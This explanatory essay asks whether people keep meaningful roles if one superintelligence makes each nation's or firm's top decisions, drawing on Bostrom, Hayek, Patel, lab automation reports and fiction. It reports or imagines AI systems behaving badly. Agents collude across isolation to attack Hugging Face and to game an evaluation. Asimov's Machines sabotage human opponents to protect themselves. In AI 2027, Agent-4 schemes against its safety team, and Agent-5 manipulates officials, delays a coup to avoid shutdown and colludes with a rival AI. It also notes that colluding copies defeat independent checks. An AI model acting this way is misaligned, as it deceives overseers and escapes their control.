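# Would People Still Have Meaningful Roles if One Superintelligence Made Each Nation's Top Decisions?

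## The scenario and what would count as a meaningful role

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Suppose that each nation, and each large organisation within it, lets one such system make its top-level decisions. These decisions set goals, budgets, rules and the use of force, and every lower decision must follow them. The system in charge is the one with the most computing power and the widest access to data, accounts and machinery. People still staff the ministries, hospitals and firms alongside lesser AIs, but they work to its plans. A transport minister might choose which bridge to repair first, but the AI has already fixed how much the country spends on bridges and can overrule the minister's choice.

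"One system" may mean millions of running copies. If the copies share goals, memory and plans, they act as a single decision-maker (an integrated agent). This sharing is one reason control might become concentrated. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects a firm made of such copies to look from outside like a unified intelligence. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez, expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control effectively everything, from robot armies to the information people see. A country could reach this point through a deliberate transfer of authority (a handover) or by drifting into it.

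The scenario is still hypothetical. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, treats superintelligence as yet to come. Estimates of when it will arrive vary. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think it could arrive as soon as 2027. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that same month that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year if trends continued, though they might not. The most striking evidence of present ability comes from mathematics. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude, together with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which computers verify proofs, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer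 can verify each line of such a proof, but no comparable check exists for a national budget. Progress is also uneven. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in early December, more intelligent but a step backwards on many forms of usefulness.

### A world government, a crowd of AIs and an adviser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that people everywhere adopted and enforced on one another. The people living under it could pursue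 quite different aims and elect those who set its goals.

Each nation's ruling AI would control taxation and territory at home, but it could not rule out threats from abroad, because other nations would have ruling AIs of their own. Bostrom lists several ways other states can limit the damage when one state goes bad: rivals may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and more successful societies offer a model for reform or revolution. A bad global singleton would face none of these checks. With one AI per nation, they all remain possible in principle, although emigration would be much less useful if every available destination had the same form of government.

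There could also be many competing AIs, with none in charge of a country. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Inoue, classifies the possibilities as Aristotle classified regimes, by how many rule and for whose benefit. A singleton is rule by one. A "multipolar" world, where states or companies each hold a share of the technology and compete, is rule by a few. An "ecosystem" of AIs, people and firms that depend on one another is rule by many. The scenario of one AI per nation fits two of these categories. It is rule by one for each nation's citizens but rule by a few across nations, where Inoue expects competition to push the few towards serving themselves. Inoue bases these expectations on analogy with human regimes, so they are more useful for classifying outcomes than for estimating how likely each is.

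An AI that only advises is different again, at least in theory. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes three types of AI from the book. An *oracle* only answers questions; a *genie* carries out a command and then waits for another; a *sovereign* acts on its own to pursue objectives, which may be long-term. The scenario puts a sovereign at the top of each nation. Bostrom saw little difference between a genie and a sovereign, and thought each type could more or less imitate the others.

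Courts have already had to separate advice from decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they received warnings about its limits. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this arrangement works when the gap in ability is modest, because the judge can still reach an independent view. With a superintelligent adviser, it might fail without anyone changing a rule. The essay *machine organizations* (2026) imagines the head of an AI company who keeps the title and attends the important meetings while the company's model handles almost all internal correspondence and strategic planning. The staff approve the model's work without seriously checking it. The organisation chart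 would still list the model as an assistant, although it would be making the top-level decisions.

### Why one leader per nation is a middle case

Whether the world ends up with one ruling AI or many depends largely on how far ahead the leader is. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes how a project might acquire one. The project builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work), the AGI speeds up AI research, and superintelligence follows quickly. The project could then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building superintelligence. The paper calls these examples speculative.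 It says the outcome depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how far one project can sustain it without outside help.

Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on what rivals have. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might be insufficient now. Domination also requires more than the power to destroy. A nuclear-armed state can threaten to destroy another country and still be unable to govern it.

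If no system had a large lead even in its own country, several AIs and their backers would have to bargain over each country's decisions, much as parties and firms do today. If one system had a large lead everywhere, it could become a singleton. For each nation to have one leading system, that system's lead must therefore be decisive at home but not abroad. The lead at home is fairly easy to explain because, as Forethought points out, a government starts with far more force than any company on its soil and can watch a leading AI company and seize it if necessary.

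Keeping the nations level with one another is harder. Other countries might threaten war, or cut off components for making advanced chips, until the leader shares its model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a case in which rivals deter one another by threatening sabotage, which it calls "mutually assured AI malfunction". No nation pulls far ahead, and the balance lasts until they reach a treaty that AIs enforce. However, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive.

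That argument assumes that access to AI settles geopolitical outcomes almost by itself. A reader who replied to the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* doubts this, because the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government. The comparison has some force, but in all three wars the stronger power needed local people to cooperate, and the two sides of this debate disagree about whether a superintelligence would. If AI does take over its own research, it seems safer to assume that leads would grow, and the middle case would then last only as long as nations worked to maintain it.

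### Four kinds of role, and leverage

"Meaningful role" can refer to at least four things. A good job often supplies several of them together, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Kind of role | What the person has | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Their choice settles what happens, and the AI cannot set it aside | A patient who refuses an operation |
| Checking | They can detect a bad decision and block it | An auditor who finds a false figure and will not sign off the accounts |
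| Productive | Their work adds output that others would miss, and it can earn a wage | A farmer |
| Personal purpose | The activity matters to them and to those around them, whether or not anyone needs its output | An amateur cellist in a weekly quartet |

The patient's case shows that a deciding role does not require superior knowledge. The surgeon understands the operation far better but must still accept the patient's refusal. A constitutional monarch is in nearly the opposite position, with an office, a full diary and quite possibly a strong sense of purpose, while ministers and Parliament make the decisions. In Britain, no bill becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has withheld it since 1708. A nation's president and parliament could likewise keep their offices while a superintelligence made the top decisions.

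Checking requires both the ability to spot a problem and the power to act on it, and a person can easily have one without the other. An auditor who spots a false figure but cannot withhold approval is not an effective check, and neither is a clerk who must sign the accounts but cannot read them. Legislators have both the ability and the power when they oversee central banks. They know less about monetary policy than the bankers do and do not set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them through the appointments process. Rost attributes this to a gap in expertise small enough for legislators, with help from staff economists, to judge performance for themselves.

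People can still do productive work after losing all control. In one version of the automated company in *machine organizations*, AI replaces the chief executive, researchers and sales staff, but the data centre technicians remain. Their work is as necessary as before and they get paid if they show up, though they have practically no say over the company's direction.

The cellist earns nothing from the quartet and governs nobody. If she quit, the other three players would mind, but hardly anyone else would notice. Recordings of far better musicians have been cheap for decades, yet amateurs still meet to play. So the existence of better performers does not by itself make playing pointless, though a hobby alongside a working life is a much easier test than a whole life without needed work.

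*Leverage* is the power people have because those who rule need their work, taxes or obedience. The other roles often depend on it, but it is not a fifth role, since people may have leverage without using it or knowing they have it. Train drivers have leverage because a strike stops the trains. A single farmer has almost none, because buyers can go elsewhere, but a country's farmers together have a great deal. *machine organizations* argues that employees hold most of the power at OpenAI because they can stop working at any time. Many of them publicly backed Sam Altman, the chief executive, against the board in November 2023. If models did their work, that power would pass to the models. The law may give people a vote or a veto, but once those in power need nothing from them, whether the law is upheld depends on goodwill or on how the AI was built.

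### Alignment, command and daily life

The scenario raises three questions: whether the AI is aligned, who (if anyone) commands it, and what people do all day. A good answer to one does not settle the others.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend or value. A country could have a lawful elected government in command and jobs for everyone and still suffer serious harm because the AI misread or ignored what the government wanted.

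Even if a superintelligence is aligned, it still matters who commands it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends troops to take the data centres, and the AI defeats them. Congress orders DARPA to surrender control, and DARPA refuses. The coup is possible because the AI is aligned with the programme head. Forethought thinks an AGI aligned to a private company's chief executive would probably lead to autocracy in practice too.

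Critics of the DARPA story reply that insiders often defect, leak or sabotage when someone grabs power illegitimately, and that data centres depend on their host country for energy and staff. Both replies depend on people having leverage, so they are strong while the AI needs people and weaken as it needs them less. The essay also allows for an aligned AI that protects democracy by refusing orders that violate civil liberties. But nobody would fully command such a system, and its designers could not correct a mistake in the values they gave it.

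There may also be nobody in command. OpenAI concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, and proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. Rost reaches a compatible view through a different argument. He assumes an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate, tests it against six requirements of good government, and finds structural failures on four. One of the four is non-domination, the republican idea that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them unchecked, whether or not they do. A benevolent superintelligence fails this requirement if citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions, however well it treats them. The argument is conceptual and depends on the gap in ability being as wide as Rost supposes.

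Inoue's grid is an example of how easily these questions merge. In the singleton case, it gives a philosopher king if alignment succeeds and a tyranny if it fails. The grid treats "the AI, or the organisation that possesses it" as one ruler, so it doesn't address who commands the AI. It also leaves out how the subjects spend their time.

The answer to that last question can be bad for its own reasons. An AI could pursue what people value, under a parliament able to overrule it, while nobody's work adds anything the machines couldn't supply. Under a dictator with an obedient AI, farmers might still farm and quartets might still play, but none of them could stop anything the dictator ordered.

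## A company run by one AI

A company is a simpler case than a country. Its owners want a return, it can replace its staff, and nobody expects its chief executive to face an election. The chief executive already sets the budget and strategy, and leaves other decisions to staff mostly because of limits on time and information that AI could ease.

### Copies that share a memory

Patel uses Google as an example of a firm that AI might fully automate. Google cannot hire a million engineers as good as its best ones, because few such people exist and each took decades to train. Training an AI engineer would also be expensive, but Google would pay for it only once, and each further copy would cost only the computing power to run it. Google could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign a thousand copies to different projects.

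Copying would change management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot oversee 200,000 employees, so 30,000 middle managers carry his intentions down and send filtered reports back up. In Patel's firm, copies of an AI chief executive do all of those jobs, review the code and answer the customers. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out smaller, specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. It might read their written summaries, exchange the internal numbers that models compute with, or have the lessons edited directly into its weights. A human firm loses much of what an experienced saleswoman knows about its customers when she leaves, but Patel's firm would keep that knowledge, and every branch could use it.

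A shared memory could spare a company both the information lost between layers of management and the conversations needed to avoid that loss. Suppose an order passes through five layers and each preserves 90% of its content. The people at the bottom receive 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of what the boss meant. If their reply loses as much on the way up, about 35% survives the round trip. The firm could abolish the layers and let everyone talk to everyone, but the number of conversations would soon become unmanageable. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Most large organisations accept some loss of content because their people don't have time for that many conversations.

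Copies with a common memory avoid much of both problems. Each copy can read the original order and coordinate through one shared record instead of with 99 colleagues. Some difficulty remains because copies working on different tasks learn different things at the same time. The central AI has to decide which lessons to keep and what to do when they conflict.

The essay also suggests why the system with the most computing power would be the one in charge. A single strategic decision at a firm of Google's size can be worth billions, so Patel thinks the firm might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI. The AI could then simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover of eBay, for instance, and compare a thousand alternatives. An AI that unblocks drains needs far less computing power, so the owners would put theirs where the most valuable decisions were made.

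Firms like this would probably be much larger than today's. The economist Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of negotiating a new deal for every task, which implies that they grow when internal coordination gets cheaper. Automated companies could also copy themselves into new industries. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who observes that excellent companies fail to take over every industry because they consist of people, who can't be copied.

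Even so, Patel doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. A company needs an outside measure of whether its plans are succeeding, which in a market is profit and loss, and a firm that grew too large might drift from what customers wanted. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also assumes that the copies all pursue the company's interests. Shared memory would not ensure this, because it would spread bad aims through the firm as efficiently as good ones.

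### Knowledge that never reaches head office

Economists debated whether one authority could plan an economy long before anyone proposed that a machine should do it. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gave the best-known reason for doubt. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among the people who are there. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Such knowledge cannot reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make such decisions.

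The man on the spot still has to fit his decision in with everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices let him do this. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result, but he denied that anyone could ever give it that information.

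Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI may overturn that assumption. They point out that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning people find it hard to put into words. AI can now extract some of it from sales records, transcripts of expert workers and data from vehicles on the road. Once recorded, it costs almost nothing to send to head office. AI also lets head office absorb more of it. Some estimates put conscious human reasoning as low as 60 bits per second, while the AI models the paper discusses could take in hundreds of pages at once, and sometimes a couple of thousand.

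They develop the argument with a model of a business that has a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. They use it to work out who should own the ovens, which matters because ownership gives a person more reason to put effort into the business. A manager who owns her ovens can still run the café alone if she falls out with the chain, so she gains from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she cannot pass that knowledge on to anyone else, the chain does best when she owns the ovens.

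If the knowledge can move, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. In a chain with two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6. For a chain of N similar cafés, of which headquarters has the capacity to coordinate only K, the condition becomes

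λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can handle 20 of them, central ownership pays if λ exceeds about 6. If an AI lets headquarters handle all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.2. The threshold falls because headquarters can now read everything, while the cafés' interdependence and the managers' ability stay the same. Central ownership might pay even below these thresholds, since the formulas give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones.

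Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of the same shift in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system at headquarters that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers then chose what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. Cheaper transport and the buying power of big chains may account for much of that decline. The biscuit shops are better evidence of the shift, because the manager kept a productive role, with a title and a wage, after software had taken most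 of her deciding role.

The same technology could move decisions away from headquarters. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, while franchisees often work from a manual. If AI made headquarters' skills available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and would have less reason to join one. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also points to platforms such as Shopify, which handle payments and logistics for millions of sellers who still decide what to sell.

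Goldfarb's argument requires AI to spread widely and remain under human control. It fits a world of capable assistants better than one of superintelligence. If the restaurant owner's AI were far better than she was at choosing the menu, the site and the prices, she might own the restaurant but decide very little. If every restaurant in town used the same model, the owners would be legally independent, but one model would make most of their choices.

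Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local. Rare situations leave few records to learn from, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals take minutes to reach it. The law may also require a human pilot, or people may simply want a human judge. They expect the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves, whereas those for the pilot and the judge last as long as people insist on them.

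Another objection to central planning would hold even if AI recorded everything. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private owners to buy and sell factories and machines, no genuine prices for them can form, so a planner cannot tell an efficient use from a wasteful one. The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) applies this to AI from a firmly libertarian standpoint, arguing that Amazon can plan on an enormous scale because it owns property and trades at market prices, while a socialist minister could not plan even tiny Estonia's economy. The argument would apply to a single AI that owned everything, but not to Patel's company, which still buys and sells in a market. A ruling AI could avoid much of the difficulty by leaving markets in place and deciding only budgets and rules.

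### Many narrow services and the cost of a shared mistake

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single AI that oversees everything. He argued that AI could exceed human ability in every area as a large collection of services, none of which is a general agent with long-term goals. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design a drug, another predict its side effects, and a third plan the trial. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any service having plans for the company. People would choose what to ask for and which results to act on, which would give them a deciding role even if every service were better at its task than they are.

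Separate services bring back the coordination problems that Patel's firm avoids. Each handover can lose information, and someone must coordinate the services. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which groups of AI agents often failed to beat one strong agent with good tools, though the studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Competitive pressure would tempt a company to combine its services, but the harm from a mistake they all share may be a reason to keep them separate.

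Suppose eleven deciders at a bank vote on every loan application. Each gets 10% of them wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least six of them err on the same application, which happens about 0.03% of the time, or roughly once in 3,400 applications. If the bank replaces them with eleven identical copies of one decider, which see the same file and make the same mistakes, the vote is always unanimous and is wrong 10% of the time.

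Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If half of each voter's errors come from a blind spot that all eleven share, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, and adding voters hardly helps. Human experts share blind spots too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks underestimated the same mortgage risks. Copies of an AI can disagree, because their answers are partly random and the bank can show them different evidence. Voting can cancel out those random differences, but not a mistake that all the copies learned in training.

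The example also assumes equal ability, which favours the independent group. Even without a second opinion, a superintelligence that misjudged one application in 10,000 would do better than the eleven people. Its rare mistakes could still be more dangerous than theirs, because they would happen in every branch at once and another system with the same training might not notice them. A bank could pay for a second system with different training, or keep people who are worse on average but make different mistakes. Either would give up some of the savings from using one system.

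### What the laboratories' own companies show

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a very small version of the automated company, which Anthropic tried that year with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging service, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and let employees talk it into discounts. It also told some customers to pay into an account it had made up.

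In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added another Claude as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became uncommon. The chief executive contributed little to the improvement, because it granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Manager and shopkeeper were both Claude, and both had trouble refusing requests, which is a small example of a supervisor sharing the weakness of the worker it supervises. The experiment is weak evidence of what AI can run today, because it involved one low-stakes shop whose customers enjoyed tricking it, and its models are now well out of date.

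Much more of Anthropic's business now depends on Claude. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

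People supervise this work only loosely. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system selected roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. The staff who direct the agents also see some of their work, but another machine does the first check on most decisions.

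People still slow the work down, however. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, where agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint, and that the company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If people must do a fifth of the work at their old pace, the job can never go more than five times faster, however fast the AI becomes.

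The rule gives a company a reason to reduce the human share even if nobody there wants to be ruled by an AI. Each approval a manager drops saves time, and it saves more as the AI gets faster. A company that kept all its approvals could lose business to one that didn't.

The jobs that remain involve more judgement. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* gives details of the same workforce study, which combined company data with 17 interviews. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, though the company had tripled in size in a year. Hiring managers cared more about independence and good judgement than about any particular technical skill. That fits with Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which found large gaps in Claude's judgement when it had to choose goals. For now, people at the company do much of the decision-making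 because they are still better at it, but they could lose that advantage with the next model.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Agents that need help this often are not yet running a department, although many of the long tasks succeeded without help.

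Both laboratories measured themselves, and both are trying to persuade investors and governments that their AI is important. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as office messages, and used its own models to rate them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, made a more independent estimate after working with Anthropic from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research, mostly as an assistant to people. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

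Even with those cuts, METR's estimate is more believable than the staff's own. In informal office polls, some employees claimed the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written earlier in the year, had warned that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

### One agent or a crowd?

The idea of an integrated agent got an unplanned test in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some of its training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another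 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scoring them.

These agents were only partly integrated, and they seem more like a crowd in which a majority organised itself than like Patel's single mind. They came to share a plan, and those that joined in seem to have had a common goal. But they did not start with a common memory, since they had to message one another to find out what the others knew. Around 500 took no part in the attack.

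Such a crowd can still defeat safeguards that treat its members as separate. A company might ask one copy to check another's work, or require several copies to agree before a payment goes out. The calculations for independent deciders assume that each makes up its own mind, but agents that can confer might agree on the same wrong answer. The incident also counts against Patel's hope that an automated firm would have no trouble with employees who pursue their own ends. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but on something their owner had not asked for and had to stop.

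### The board, the owners and the technicians

Patel expects the relationship between a company and its shareholders to get worse, because the AI at the top would have complete information about the business while the shareholders would have as little as they do now. A board can dismiss a human chief executive because its members can follow the main arguments and appoint someone else. If directors could not follow the AI's reasoning, they would need another AI to explain it, and that AI might be a copy of the one under review.

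Directors would still have the accounts. A director can see that a company has lost money for three years without understanding its strategy, and can insist on a change if the company's rules allow it. But losses appear in the accounts late, and some kinds of harm never appear there. Criminal law would also be much less effective. A court can jail an executive who orders a fraud, but if the executive only signs what the AI has decided, a prison sentence would leave the AI running the company.

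*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes companies of roughly this kind. The first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, but automated management then spreads quickly. Many companies end up with a human board, human workers doing the tasks that suit people best, and practically nobody in between. Physical jobs last until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. This order of events is plausible because software that can plan a warehouse already exists, while a robot that can do every job inside one does not. For some years, a technician in such a company might be hard to replace and have real leverage, while the directors might approve plans that none of them could have written.

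## One AI for each nation: Asimov's Machines and AI 2027

A country's leaders could end up like the directors of that company, approving plans that none of them could have written. Asimov (1950) describes such leaders in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. By 2052, Earth has four Regions. A Machine plans each Region's economy, and a human Vice-Co-ordinator holds the top office. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, oversees all four Regions. The Machines are robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm people or to let people come to harm. War and famine have ended, and hardly anyone is out of work.

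### What Asimov's coordinators do

Ching Hso-lin, in Shanghai, is responsible for the welfare of 1.7 billion people and calls his job largely a "sinecure". It gives him social standing, but the Machine does the work. His colleague in Geneva says not much is expected of her. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region from Nigeria, insists that the Machine is only a convenience his people could manage without, but admits that they follow its instructions.

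Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, makes the best case that people still matter. He points out that expert buyers grade cotton by pulling a tuft from a bale, feeling it and even touching it with their tongues. They cannot explain how they do it, so nobody can turn their skill into data for the Machine. Hayek thought a central planner could never have this sort of local knowledge. Mackenzie expects the world to keep needing people who find new data and ask the right questions.

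Byerley is worried because the Machines seem to be making small mistakes. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. He asks the research director of the company that makes the Machines to check them, and the director replies that no human could. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain that helped design a more complicated one, and the Machines came out of the tenth such step. When the two men ask a Machine to explain the steel error, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." People have lost the role of checking the Machines, because they can neither inspect them nor get them to explain themselves.

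Byerley suspects sabotage because members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from a Machine, were involved in each failure he has looked into. He thinks they are ignoring the Machine's instructions, and he wants to ban the Society and remove its members from responsible posts. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience cannot work, because each time a manager departs from the Machine's instructions, the Machine learns how he tends to disobey and allows for it in its next answer.

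Suppose a Machine needs 100 tons of steel from a manager who always makes 10% more than it orders. It orders about 91 tons and gets 100, so his defiance changes nothing. This works only because he is predictable. If he tossed a coin to decide whether to make 10% too much or too little, no single order would guarantee 100 tons. The Machine could still correct the total through another steelworks, but it would have no remedy if everyone ignored it at once.

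Calvin thinks the Machines are guarding against that. In her view, they caused the small failures themselves, to move their opponents out of positions of influence. One member of the Society ran an iodine plant until the Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city. He now works there as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility. Another was in charge of the canal until the Machine found a mistake in his calculations. He protested that it had given him a different answer the first time, and resigned. Calvin reasons that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and that they protect themselves first because losing them would do humanity great economic harm. She admits that this is a guess, and the Machines will not confirm it.

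Most people in the story keep their productive role. The Tropic Region is short of labour, and the former plant owner still earns a living. However, the Machines make the top decisions. Byerley could order his ban, but Calvin predicts that he would meet constant trouble. He may not even be a human leader, because she also believes that he is a robot.

Having four Machines makes little difference to any of this. All four serve humanity as a whole, and each uses the others' results in its own calculations, so no Region can play one Machine off against another. Asimov also guarantees their good intentions by making the First Law unbreakable. AI 2027, the best-known recent scenario of this kind, gives its AIs no such law, and its two leading systems have different goals.

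### How two projects pull ahead

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They present it as their best guess at one of many possible futures, and warn that it becomes much less certain after 2026.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its AI to do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without that help. Progress reaches three times the normal pace in January 2027, ten times in June and fifty times in September, when OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully. Their relationship to the AIs is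 roughly like that of the company's board to the company.

China creates a single national AI project by government order. It merges its researchers into a group led by one company, DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. They copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours. By August DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power, but this is only 10% of the world's total, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its research runs at less than half the speed.

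The White House considers copying the Chinese approach. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

In September OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The safety team finds signs that it is working against them. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

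### If the committee keeps going

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, becomes the best adviser officials have ever had. It explains complicated issues well and finds ways to get things done. It also slants its advice and arranges favours between politicians. It could probably stage a coup at this point, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. By the middle of 2028 it controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for major decisions, but it almost always gets it.

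Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons. China's AIs tell their government the same thing about America. Each government responds by giving its AI more control over weapons and factories. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have agreed to support each other against the humans. They have different goals, but neither wants to fight the other.

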